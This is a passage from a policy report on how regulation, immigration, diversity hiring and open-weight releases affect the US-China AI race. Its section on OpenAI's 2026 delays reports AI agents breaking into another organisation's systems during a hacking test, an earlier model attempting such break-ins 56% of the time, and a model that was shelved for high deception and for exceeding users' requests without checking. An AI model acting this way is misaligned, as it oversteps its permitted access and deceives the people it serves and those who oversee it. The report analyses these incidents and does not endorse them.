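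The dispute then moved to the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump tried again with Executive Order 14365. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws.

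California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is the most relevant to the race because so many leading developers are based there. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model at release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It doesn't require approval, so a developer can release a model the same day it finishes the report. The law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes the start-ups Trump said he was worried about.

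Few estimates of what this costs have been published, but OpenAI's response suggests that the extra burden on the largest companies is small. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian law and a European code. It applies parts of an older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI describes some of its internal practices as going beyond what the law requires. A law that mostly requires a company to do what it already does can't slow it down much. The same law might slow a competitor without such a policy, and the paperwork would grow if many states passed different versions.

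In March 2025, OpenAI warned the government that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security", as Abiri recounts. But eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documents "should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. This requirement would be much more intrusive than anything in SB 53, since it would apply during training and not just at release.

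### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI had changed its mind after some bad experiences. In the summer of 2026, its agents broke into another organisation's systems while taking a hacking test, which it calls the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it isolated its research computers better and extended its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

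OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model, and would expand its safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the large training run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, and its president called the model a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

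These delays matter more to the American lead than a delayed release would, because they affected training. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI's own researchers also had to wait for better models. But the known pauses lasted weeks, and the lead is months long.

The monitoring permanently takes compute away from research. OpenAI estimates that it needs roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (the running of a model) that it monitors. If a laboratory monitored everything it did, a fixed budget would pay for about 17% less research (1 − 1/1.2). If monitored inference made up half of its work, the loss would be about 9%. Suppose that progress depends only on compute and that the follower does no such monitoring. A leader slowed by 17% would lose an eight-month lead in 48 months, and one slowed by 9% would lose it in 88 months. The real slowdown is probably smaller,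 because much of the compute used in training goes to calculations that this system does not monitor.

Some of the lost time resulted from too little caution earlier. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards it already used on its products would have prevented the break-in, so it might have avoided the two-week pause if it had also used them in research. In tests modelled on the incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the pause can't explain all of it.

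At the end of September OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

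OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Customers who had expected a new model in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer, depending on the planned release date. The effect on the frontier is harder to estimate. If GPT-6.2 would have arrived in November anyway, the company lost a few weeks of sales because of the cancellation, but its progress wasn't lastingly affected. If engineers put off work on GPT-6.2 to investigate the deception, later models may have been delayed too.

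A developer with no interest in safety might also have cancelled GPT-6.1, because businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them. The hold was partly a values constraint and partly ordinary quality control. OpenAI could also reverse it. In its April 2025 safety policy, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this behaviour. A legal requirement on all American developers would remove their temptation to relax safeguards when competing with each other, but not when competing with Chinese companies.

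### What Europe's data protection law did to apps

OpenAI's case has no control group, since there was only one GPT-6.1 Astra. Economists have better data on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. It imposes some of the same burdens as a requirement for approval before release, especially documentation and uncertainty, though it does not require such approval.

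*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most alarming estimate. It compares 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store before and after the GDPR took effect, using data from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%.

In Janßen and colleagues' theory, developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed its cost, but they can't predict revenue accurately. A law that raises costs therefore deters some apps that would have become hits, as well as worthless ones. The data fit this, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a mathematical model of the market, the researchers estimate that in the long run the law would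 reduce the value users get from apps by 32% and total use by 30.6%.

Janßen and colleagues had no group of unaffected apps for comparison, so something else that happened in 2018 could explain the drop. They acknowledge that such apps are difficult to find, because the GDPR applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever it is based.

Google's removal of outdated apps is a likely explanation for the decline in its store, according to a University of Oxford critique (2022). In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet new technical standards, and it then removed huge numbers of outdated ones for the first time. The decline began almost two months before the GDPR took effect, with a loss of 116,654 apps in a single day. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no similar drop. The number of apps there was constant as the law took effect,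 then resumed a slow decline that had begun in 2016.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. It is less damaging to the finding about new apps, because a purge of old apps doesn't stop developers from launching others. But the Oxford critics point out that Google also made its reviews stricter and changed its search results. Janßen and colleagues also have some independent evidence from a survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had gone out of business. The law probably reduced the supply of new apps, but nobody has established by how much.

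Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used a stronger design in a 2021 study of venture capital. They compared investment in European and American technology companies before and after the GDPR took effect, so that worldwide changes would affect both groups. European companies raised less money relative to American ones, in fewer rounds. Some of that difference could be money that moved from Europe to America, in which case the comparison overstates Europe's own loss. But such a move would affect their relative position twice, because Europe would lose the money and America would gain it.

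These studies cover small firms and the investors who fund them. A company with twenty employees pays nearly as much for legal advice as one with two thousand, so the same rule may be a heavy burden for an app developer and a trivial one for Google. The results are therefore better evidence about the spread of AI than about the development of frontier models.

### Whether regulation has to cause much delay

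Abiri reads the evidence much more optimistically. He argues that well-designed rules slow innovation only slightly and can even speed it up, and that how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. His evidence is uneven, and most of it comes from other industries.

In finance, Abiri relies on Britain's regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products on real customers under supervision. He notes that companies that completed the tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which firms to admit, and it presumably chose promising ones. Cornelli and colleagues, whom Abiri also cites, compared firms that entered at different times and found a real but much smaller benefit: entry raised funding by 15%. The sandbox also shortened authorisation by 40% compared with the regulator's usual procedure, but this doesn't show that it is faster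 than requiring no authorisation at all.

His evidence on medicines has the same limitation. The typical American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and gave it more resources. That is a useful lesson for any government that sets up an approval system for AI, but a 9.9-month review would still be longer than the American lead over China.

By contrast, Abiri credits a California rule requiring car manufacturers to sell vehicles without exhaust emissions with helping to create Tesla. A rule can speed up innovation when it demands a product that companies would otherwise neglect. A safety rule for AI might do the same for monitoring tools or secure computing, but it wouldn't necessarily make the models more capable. Abiri also cites a review of research on environmental rules, which concluded that their effects on competitiveness are generally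 small. This is better evidence that rules cause little drag than that they speed up innovation.

Abiri has very little evidence from AI itself. IBM reported that standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%, but the standards were voluntary and IBM sells AI governance software. In a passage about early data on AI regulation, Abiri cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear rules as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. He also gives a counterexample to his own view, the Dodd-Frank Act, which was passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and some small banks stopped offering mortgages.

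Abiri also draws on Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argued that Europe's weakness in technology is due less to regulation than to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policies and rigid labour markets. Google, Amazon and Facebook all dominated their markets long before the GDPR took effect, which supports her argument. She also argues that some rules help newcomers. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts what the largest platforms may do, which could give smaller rivals more reason to innovate.

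Bradford accepts that digital rules impose costs, especially on smaller firms. Her argument is about how much of Europe's very large gap with the United States they explain. Even if regulation explains only a small part of that gap, it could have delayed European companies by several months. A delay that long would be serious for the United States because its lead is so short.

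## Who is allowed and encouraged to do the research

Bradford partly attributed Europe's weakness in technology to restrictive immigration policies, and American employers often complain about their own country's. People often group immigration and diversity in hiring together as "inclusion", but they affect AI development differently. Immigration rules determine how many of the world's trained researchers can work in a country, while diversity programmes try to change which people already living there apply for jobs and get them.

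Limits on immigration can express values too. According to AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on some skilled workers' visas in September 2025, citing complaints that employers were hiring foreigners instead of Americans. That reason makes the fee a values constraint. Prosecutions and visa bans aimed at Chinese spying are closer to export controls, because their main purpose is to keep knowledge from a rival.

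Keeping out new researchers slows a country down gradually, because most of its researchers are already working there. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers. Each year a tenth of them leave the field and 100 newcomers replace them, 40 of them from abroad. If a new rule halves foreign recruitment and nobody takes the unfilled places, the workforce falls to 962 after two years and eventually to 800. If progress depends only on the number of researchers, the country loses about half a month of progress in two years and about nine months in ten years, which is more than most estimates of the American lead. As with content rules, the loss would be smaller if chips are scarcer than people. It would be larger if the missing researchers were unusually good. If they worked for a rival instead, the country would lose more ground because the rival would also gain researchers.

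### Where leading researchers come from and where they work

Most of the evidence on this comes from NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* followed the careers of people whose papers the conference accepted in 2022, repeating an exercise from 2019, and treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from December 2025. The earlier figures below are mostly those given by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

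| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half | 51% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

American institutions depend heavily on researchers with Chinese first degrees. They made up 27% of authors at these institutions in 2019, 38% in 2022 (according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*) and roughly 35% in 2025. In 2019, another 11% had Indian first degrees. In 2025, the share with American first degrees was also roughly 35%.

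These figures probably exaggerate China's share of the people who build frontier models. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in secretive companies that publish little. It also looked up 483 people who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese university, although the list included marketing and leadership staff.

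India has many AI workers but very few at the NeurIPS conference. Stanford HAI counts 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India, second only to the United States in data that exclude China. The Economist counted only 28 NeurIPS researchers working in India, compared with 1,810 in the United States and 2,152 in China.

Chinese researchers who were already established in America have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. The few who returned were influential. Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3.

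The Economist reports a much larger return to China. Among Chinese researchers at NeurIPS with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had gone back rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This group includes people who left soon after graduating, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already worked in America. The United States seems to be keeping its established researchers while attracting and retaining fewer young ones.

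### The 89% fall

Stanford HAI reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) misstated this as 80% of the decline happening in the last year. The last year accounts for about half of the decline. If 100 people arrived in 2017, 11 arrived in 2025. An 80% fall in the last year means that 55 arrived in 2024, so 44 of the 89 points were lost in that year.

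The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI talent from research papers, data repositories and new models. Zeki covers only talent outside China, so the figure may miss the migrants most relevant to the race, those who move directly from China to the United States. The figure may also exaggerate the latest fall if Zeki detects a move only when the person publishes from a new address.

Stanford HAI shows the net flow (arrivals minus departures) but not the yearly arrivals behind the 89%. The net flow to the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell 92% to 26.0 in 2025, so it did not decline steadily from 2017. These figures appear to be monthly averages, which would mean the net gain dropped from about 3,900 people a year to about 310. But even the peak net gain would have added less than 2% in a year to the roughly 220,000 AI authors and inventors Zeki counts in the country.

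India had the largest net outflow in 2025, at 16.9, which ThePrint called a brain drain. If the figure is monthly, India lost about 200 people that year, or 0.4% of its total. They may include some of its best researchers, but the number is too small to explain why India has no frontier model.

Other measures give stronger support for the direction of the American change than for its size. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found that international moves by people with doctorates fell by 19% in a year, and that English-speaking destinations lost ground to continental Europe. The visa fee can't be the main cause of the decline, because it took effect only in late September 2025.

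### What happens when a country limits visas

The H-1B is the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. Companies compete for 85,000 new ones a year, and the government holds a lottery because demand is much higher. Universities and non-profit research organisations don't have to enter it, as Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) explains.

In 2004 the annual limit on H-1B visas for skilled workers fell from 195,000 to 65,000 (Congress later added 20,000 for people with American graduate degrees). *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) compared multinational companies that had relied heavily on the visas with those that had not, before and after the change. Glennon also used the visa lottery, in which chance determined how many workers a company got. With both methods, she found that companies responded by employing more people abroad.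 The most globalised companies hired 0.9 people abroad for each visa the government refused. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours open immigration, the growth was largely in China, India and Canada, and was concentrated among companies that did a lot of research or depended heavily on the visas.

These are among the best causal results on any policy in the AI race, but they concern the average skilled worker in the 2000s. They also don't measure how much a relocated job harms the United States. An engineer who works for Google in Toronto still contributes to an American model, and one in Shanghai might too, but the engineer in Shanghai could more easily take that knowledge to a Chinese competitor.

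Economists have also used the lottery to study innovation, because winning and losing companies should differ only in luck. Their results conflict. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen (2022) studied the 2006 and 2007 lotteries and found that winning an extra visa did not detectably increase a company's patents, and that the new worker mostly displaced other workers. Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner found that start-ups that were luckier in the lottery later raised more outside funding and received more patents. Parag Mahajan and colleagues (2024) found that winners grew without replacing many American workers.

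Differences between companies may explain some of this. One more programmer is unlikely to change what a large outsourcing firm invents, but could matter a great deal to a start-up with ten employees. No lottery study looks separately at companies that train frontier models, and the researchers at those companies are far from typical visa holders.

### The $100,000 fee

The $100,000 fee introduced in 2025 applied to new H-1B workers who were outside the United States, so employers could hire foreign students already in the country without paying it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) estimated that the fee would have applied to about 60% of visa registrations for 2024, including 71% of those for Indians but only 16% of those for Chinese nationals, who were much more likely to be in America already.

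AI researchers would mostly have been exempt from the fee. Only 1.0% of the workers subject to it had doctorates, compared with 7.8% of those exempt, which implies that employers would have owed it for about one in six of the registered workers with doctorates. The government also changed the lottery to favor better-paid workers. In the simulation, the two policies together raised the share of winners with doctorates from 5.7% to as much as 9.5%. India's share of winners fell from 66.8% to between 55.7% and 63.5%, while China's rose by about two percentage points. A policy meant to protect American workers might therefore have slightly improved the supply of researchers to American AI companies. Universities don't use the lottery, so the simulation doesn't cover their hiring.

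The fee's measured effects are less clear. Employers had paid it only 85 times by 15 February 2026, according to a court filing reported by Particle.news' *Trump Visa Shift Squeezes H‑1B Hiring, Eases Farm Labor Access*. Registrations for the next lottery fell by 38.5%, according to AlgeriaTech, citing the magazine Rest of World. Enough registrations remained to fill the quota, so the drop may have reduced competition for visas more than the number of people who got them. New lottery rules introduced at the same time could also have discouraged some employers.

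Companies found ways around the fee. The Cato Institute's *Trump’s Other Tariff* describes recruiters who turned to recent graduates and other immigrants already in the country. *Trump’s $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026) reported that some of the most valuable start-ups had hired more H-1B workers than before. The fee was probably a greater burden on small companies that needed one particular person from abroad.

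A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026 after 20 states sued (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July, an appeals court refused to restore it while the government appealed (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The fee was in force for less than a year. CSIS's *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests* warned that the fee and the new lottery threatened to reduce innovation and strengthen global competitors. Glennon's results make that plausible for ordinary technology jobs, but no one has measured the fee's effect on AI models.

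### Knowledge that leaves with people

Supporters of restriction argue that openness also helps the rival. A researcher who has trained a frontier model knows which experiments failed, and can save a new employer months of work without copying any files. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied company files, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems while working with Chinese companies.

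DeepSeek's staff provide some evidence about legal transfers of knowledge. In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution published an analysis of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. They could trace the careers of 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had never worked or studied outside China. Another 80 had spent time at an American institution and were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of these 80 were in China by the time of the analysis.

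This shows that DeepSeek benefited from American training. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates the case by saying that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's famous model, at least if the team includes everyone credited on the papers. The Economist claims only that none of the core contributors to R1 had a foreign degree, which could be true even though many other authors had studied or worked abroad.

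Johnston and Zegart also treat the returns as a sign that America has trouble keeping people. Their sample can't establish this because it starts with people who wrote a Chinese company's papers, most of whom were bound to be in China. It would leave out anyone who trained in America and stayed to work at Google, for example. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for this purpose because it starts with people in America and follows them forward. Only a tenth of them left for China.

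Visa restrictions would have prevented some of DeepSeek's staff from learning in America, but more than half of the authors with known careers did not need to go there. Restrictions would also have kept out researchers like the 87 who stayed. The security argument is strongest for people with access to unreleased models and trade secrets, and a company can control that access without turning away students. Visa rules also can't stop DeepSeek and other companies from spreading a good deal of knowledge by publishing their models' weights.

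From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by the end of 2021. Only 19 cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and many of the others concerned academics accused of failing to disclose ties to China. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many of the high-profile cases collapsed.

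Several studies have tried to measure what the programme and similar investigations did to research:

- Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American academics. About 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who were worried may have been more likely to respond, and thinking about leaving is very different from going.
- Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 American scientists during investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries.
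- Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues (2024) compared ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others as relations between the two countries worsened. Between 2016 and 2019 the Chinese students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Ethnically Chinese scientists in America became 2 to 6% less productive.

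The last two studies have comparison groups, so they are good evidence that suspicion does some damage. It is unclear how much of that damage the China Initiative caused, because trade disputes and visa delays began at around the same time. Most of the scientists studied worked outside AI. Nobody has measured how much theft of secrets the fear of prosecution deterred, so the studies can't show whether the programme helped or harmed America's position overall.

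If a 2 to 6% loss did apply to AI, the country's total research output would fall by roughly 1 or 2%, because only about a third of leading researchers would be affected. The missing doctoral students could matter more in the long run, because some of them would have worked in America for decades.

### How China and India recruit

China has long tried to bring its scientists home. Its Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology, who can apply without a job offer.

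There is reasonable evidence that an earlier scheme worked. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang (2023) studied the Young Thousand Talents programme, which recruited early-career scientists in many fields, including chemistry and biology. The recruits were good, although the best candidates tended to stay abroad. After returning, they published more than similar scientists who had stayed overseas, mostly because China gave them more funding and larger teams. Because these results cover many fields, they don't measure how much time the programme saved China in AI.

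Returning researchers told The Economist that they had moved for jobs, interesting work and their families, so the growth of China's AI industry probably attracts people at least as much as official schemes do. Sheehan and Zhuang similarly note that five or ten years ago China had few places where a researcher could work at the frontier, and now it has several.

India's schemes require a smaller commitment. The VAIBHAV fellowship, for example, pays scientists of Indian origin to spend a month or two each year at an Indian institution while keeping their jobs abroad. These visits may help students and start collaborations, but they won't provide the full-time staff a frontier laboratory needs. There is no good estimate of the fellowship's effect on Indian AI.

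### Diversity in hiring

Programmes to widen hiring could speed up AI development by finding talented people whom employers overlook. A company that recruits only from five universities will miss good candidates at the others. Mixed teams might also notice different problems or have more varied ideas. But the programmes take staff time, and a company that put group targets ahead of ability could end up with weaker researchers. Whether a programme helps depends on what it does, because the term "diversity policy" covers both advertising a job more widely and reserving it for one group.

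Serious long-run evidence supports the argument about overlooked talent. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues (2019) estimated that 20 to 40% of the growth in American output per person between 1960 and 2010 came from better use of talent, as women and Black men entered professions that had largely excluded them. That estimate depends on an economic model. It also concerns the removal of very large barriers over fifty years, so it is weak evidence about a recruitment programme at a company in 2026.

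Studies find that diverse scientific teams do somewhat better. Bedoor AlShebli, Talal Rahwan and Wei Lee Woon (2018) analysed more than 9 million papers and found that ethnic diversity was associated with a 10.6% gain in citations. Yang Yang and colleagues (2022) found that among 6.6 million medical papers, those by mixed-gender teams were more novel and more often highly cited than those by all-male or all-female teams.

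Neither result shows that diversity made the papers better. A famous laboratory attracts applicants from around the world and also gets more citations, so its teams will be both diverse and highly cited even if one doesn't cause the other. The researchers tried to adjust for such differences but couldn't assign scientists to teams at random. Citations also depend on how visible a paper is, and a team with contacts in several countries has more people to cite it.

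Sander Hoogendoorn, Hessel Oosterbeek and Mirjam van Praag (2013) ran an experiment in which they controlled the mix of men and women in student teams that started small businesses. Teams with equal numbers of men and women had higher sales and profits than mostly male teams. This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would be, but selling products for a university course has little in common with training a language model.

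Lukas Wallrich and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports on team diversity and performance. The average correlations were positive but below 0.1, so diversity accounted for less than 1% of the differences in performance between teams. The effect was a little larger for complex and creative tasks. On this evidence, a company shouldn't expect a more diverse team to be much faster or slower.

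Business leaders have more often quoted the consulting firm McKinsey. In 2020 it reported that companies in the top quarter for ethnic diversity among executives were 36% more likely to have above-average profits than companies in the bottom quarter. Jeremiah Green and John Hand (2024) tried to reproduce McKinsey's results with large American companies in the S&P 500 and found no statistically significant relationship between executives' racial and ethnic diversity and several measures of financial performance. They pointed out that McKinsey had measured profits over the years before it measured diversity, so profitable companies might have hired more diverse executives afterwards.

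Green and Hand could not test McKinsey's sample because McKinsey had not released the companies' names, and a link between executive diversity and profits might exist in other countries. Their failure to find one also doesn't show that diversity reduces profits. Both studies concern executives and profits rather than research, and a company can be very profitable without doing any research.

Women were about 28% of AI authors and inventors in both the United States and India in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and their share had been flat since 2010 in almost every country measured. Diversity programmes did not visibly change the balance between men and women in the field as a whole over that period, so it is hard to credit or blame a change in that balance for the speed of AI development. The share might have fallen without the programmes, though, and the data don't cover race or individual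 laboratories.

No study appears to have measured the effect of diversity programmes on the pace of AI development in any of the three countries. Such a study would have to compare similar laboratories with and without these programmes, using a measure of progress that didn't mostly reflect how many chips they had. The closest thing to a test began in early 2025, when Meta ended its main diversity programmes and Google dropped its hiring targets. But both companies were also greatly increasing their spending on chips, and Meta soon offered very large pay packages to leading researchers, so nobody could attribute a change in their progress to the hiring policies alone.

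## Releasing model weights openly

A developer that releases a model's weights gives rivals a free starting point, but may gain users, improvements from outsiders and influence over what other people build. Values can lead developers to either choice, since some release weights on principle and others withhold them because they fear misuse.

Companies usually have mixed motives for releasing model weights. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that he saw open source as more cultural than commercial, and that secrecy protects a company only for a while. But openness is also a sensible strategy for a Chinese company that is behind its competitors. A foreign bank that would never send its data to a server in China might run a Chinese model on its own machines.

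### Weights, methods and outputs

A rival that downloads a model's weights can use the model the same day and retrain it for new purposes. But the rival doesn't get the training data, the record of failed experiments or the chips, so it may not be able to build the next model.

Other companies can also benefit from published designs and software. The Chinese start-up 01.AI trained its own weights for its 2023 Yi models but used the architecture, or network design, of Meta's Llama. In October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that no leading laboratory had shared such a tool before. They expect it to lower the prices other hosting companies charge for DeepSeek's models, or raise those companies' profits.

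Keeping a model's weights secret only partly protects a lead, because a rival can still collect the model's answers through an ordinary customer account and train its own model on them. This method, called distillation, requires neither the weights nor published papers.

A leader gives up more than a follower does by releasing its best model. If a leader that is six months ahead publishes its best model, companies and armies in the follower's country can use it the same day, and the leader has no advantage in usable AI until its next release. If the follower publishes instead, the leader gets a model six months worse than its own. This difference may help explain why the best American models are closed and many of the best Chinese ones are open, although American companies also earn a lot of money by selling access.

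### The lag between open and closed models

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. Its next estimate, for 1 January to 28 May 2026, was four months. It uses the same index as for its comparison of countries and works day by day:

1. It finds the open-weight model with the highest score available on that day.
2. It looks back for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than this open one.
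3. It counts the days since that date, and averages the result over the whole period.

Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag depends heavily on what it counts as "not significantly better". It repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates every model's score. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

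The choice of test affects the measured lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The model scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, 1.9 points below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Under the strict test, K2.6 was at least five months behind. Under the lenient test, that gap might count as a tie, which would shorten the lag.

Four months is probably an underestimate. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that developers of closed models don't always release their strongest ones.

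The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind. The earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one covers only five months, so the timing of one or two releases could explain the change. The later period also ended seven weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scaling01 placed about five months behind on the same index.

The lag between open and closed models depends partly on what companies choose to release, so it can differ from China's lag behind the United States, even though the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. GPT-5 scored 150.0, about nine points above the open model's 140.8. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, the open-closed lag would almost vanish, although Chinese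 laboratories would be no better at building models. Some strong Chinese models are also closed, and whenever China's best model is one of them, the open-closed lag makes China look further behind than it is.

### Who is opening and who is closing

The American government supports open models in principle. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 lets developers decide whether to release their models openly, but calls for a supportive environment, including better access to compute for start-ups and academics. It argues that open models suit businesses with sensitive data and have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. The government also wants those models to be based on American values.

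The supply of American open models has not always matched this ambition. Meta was once the leading American developer of open models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's service. Reflection, an American start-up, released Beam 1.0 in October. Brand and Lambert call it the strongest American open model under a permissive licence, though not the most capable open model overall.

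Chinese companies have released much larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any recent flagship from its domestic rivals (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). EconoTimes reported that Moonshot began selling access to an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. For those 12 days, customers could get the model only from Moonshot.

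Anyone may legally run a model this large, but most users lack the hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, so just holding them requires 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will therefore rent the model from a hosting company.

Chinese developers seem to be becoming more selective about what they release openly. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's service, although Alibaba still opens smaller models. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, but the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a licence specific to that model. Brand and Lambert think licences are becoming more restrictive overall.

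The Chinese government may also want more control. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the proposal was overblown, because open-source technology would get automatic approval. Still, the ministry could tighten the approval procedure later.

In the same month, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted the use of DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert point out that it is unclear how this affects Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are American and open but have long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models in training. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, found that officials in July faced difficult questions, including whether to restrict Chinese open models more widely in the United States.

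### Who uses Chinese models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16% for American developers. Hobbyists, community groups and developers in other countries accounted for much of the rest.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. An automated system may download the same small model thousands of times, while a hosting company can download a large one once and serve a million people.

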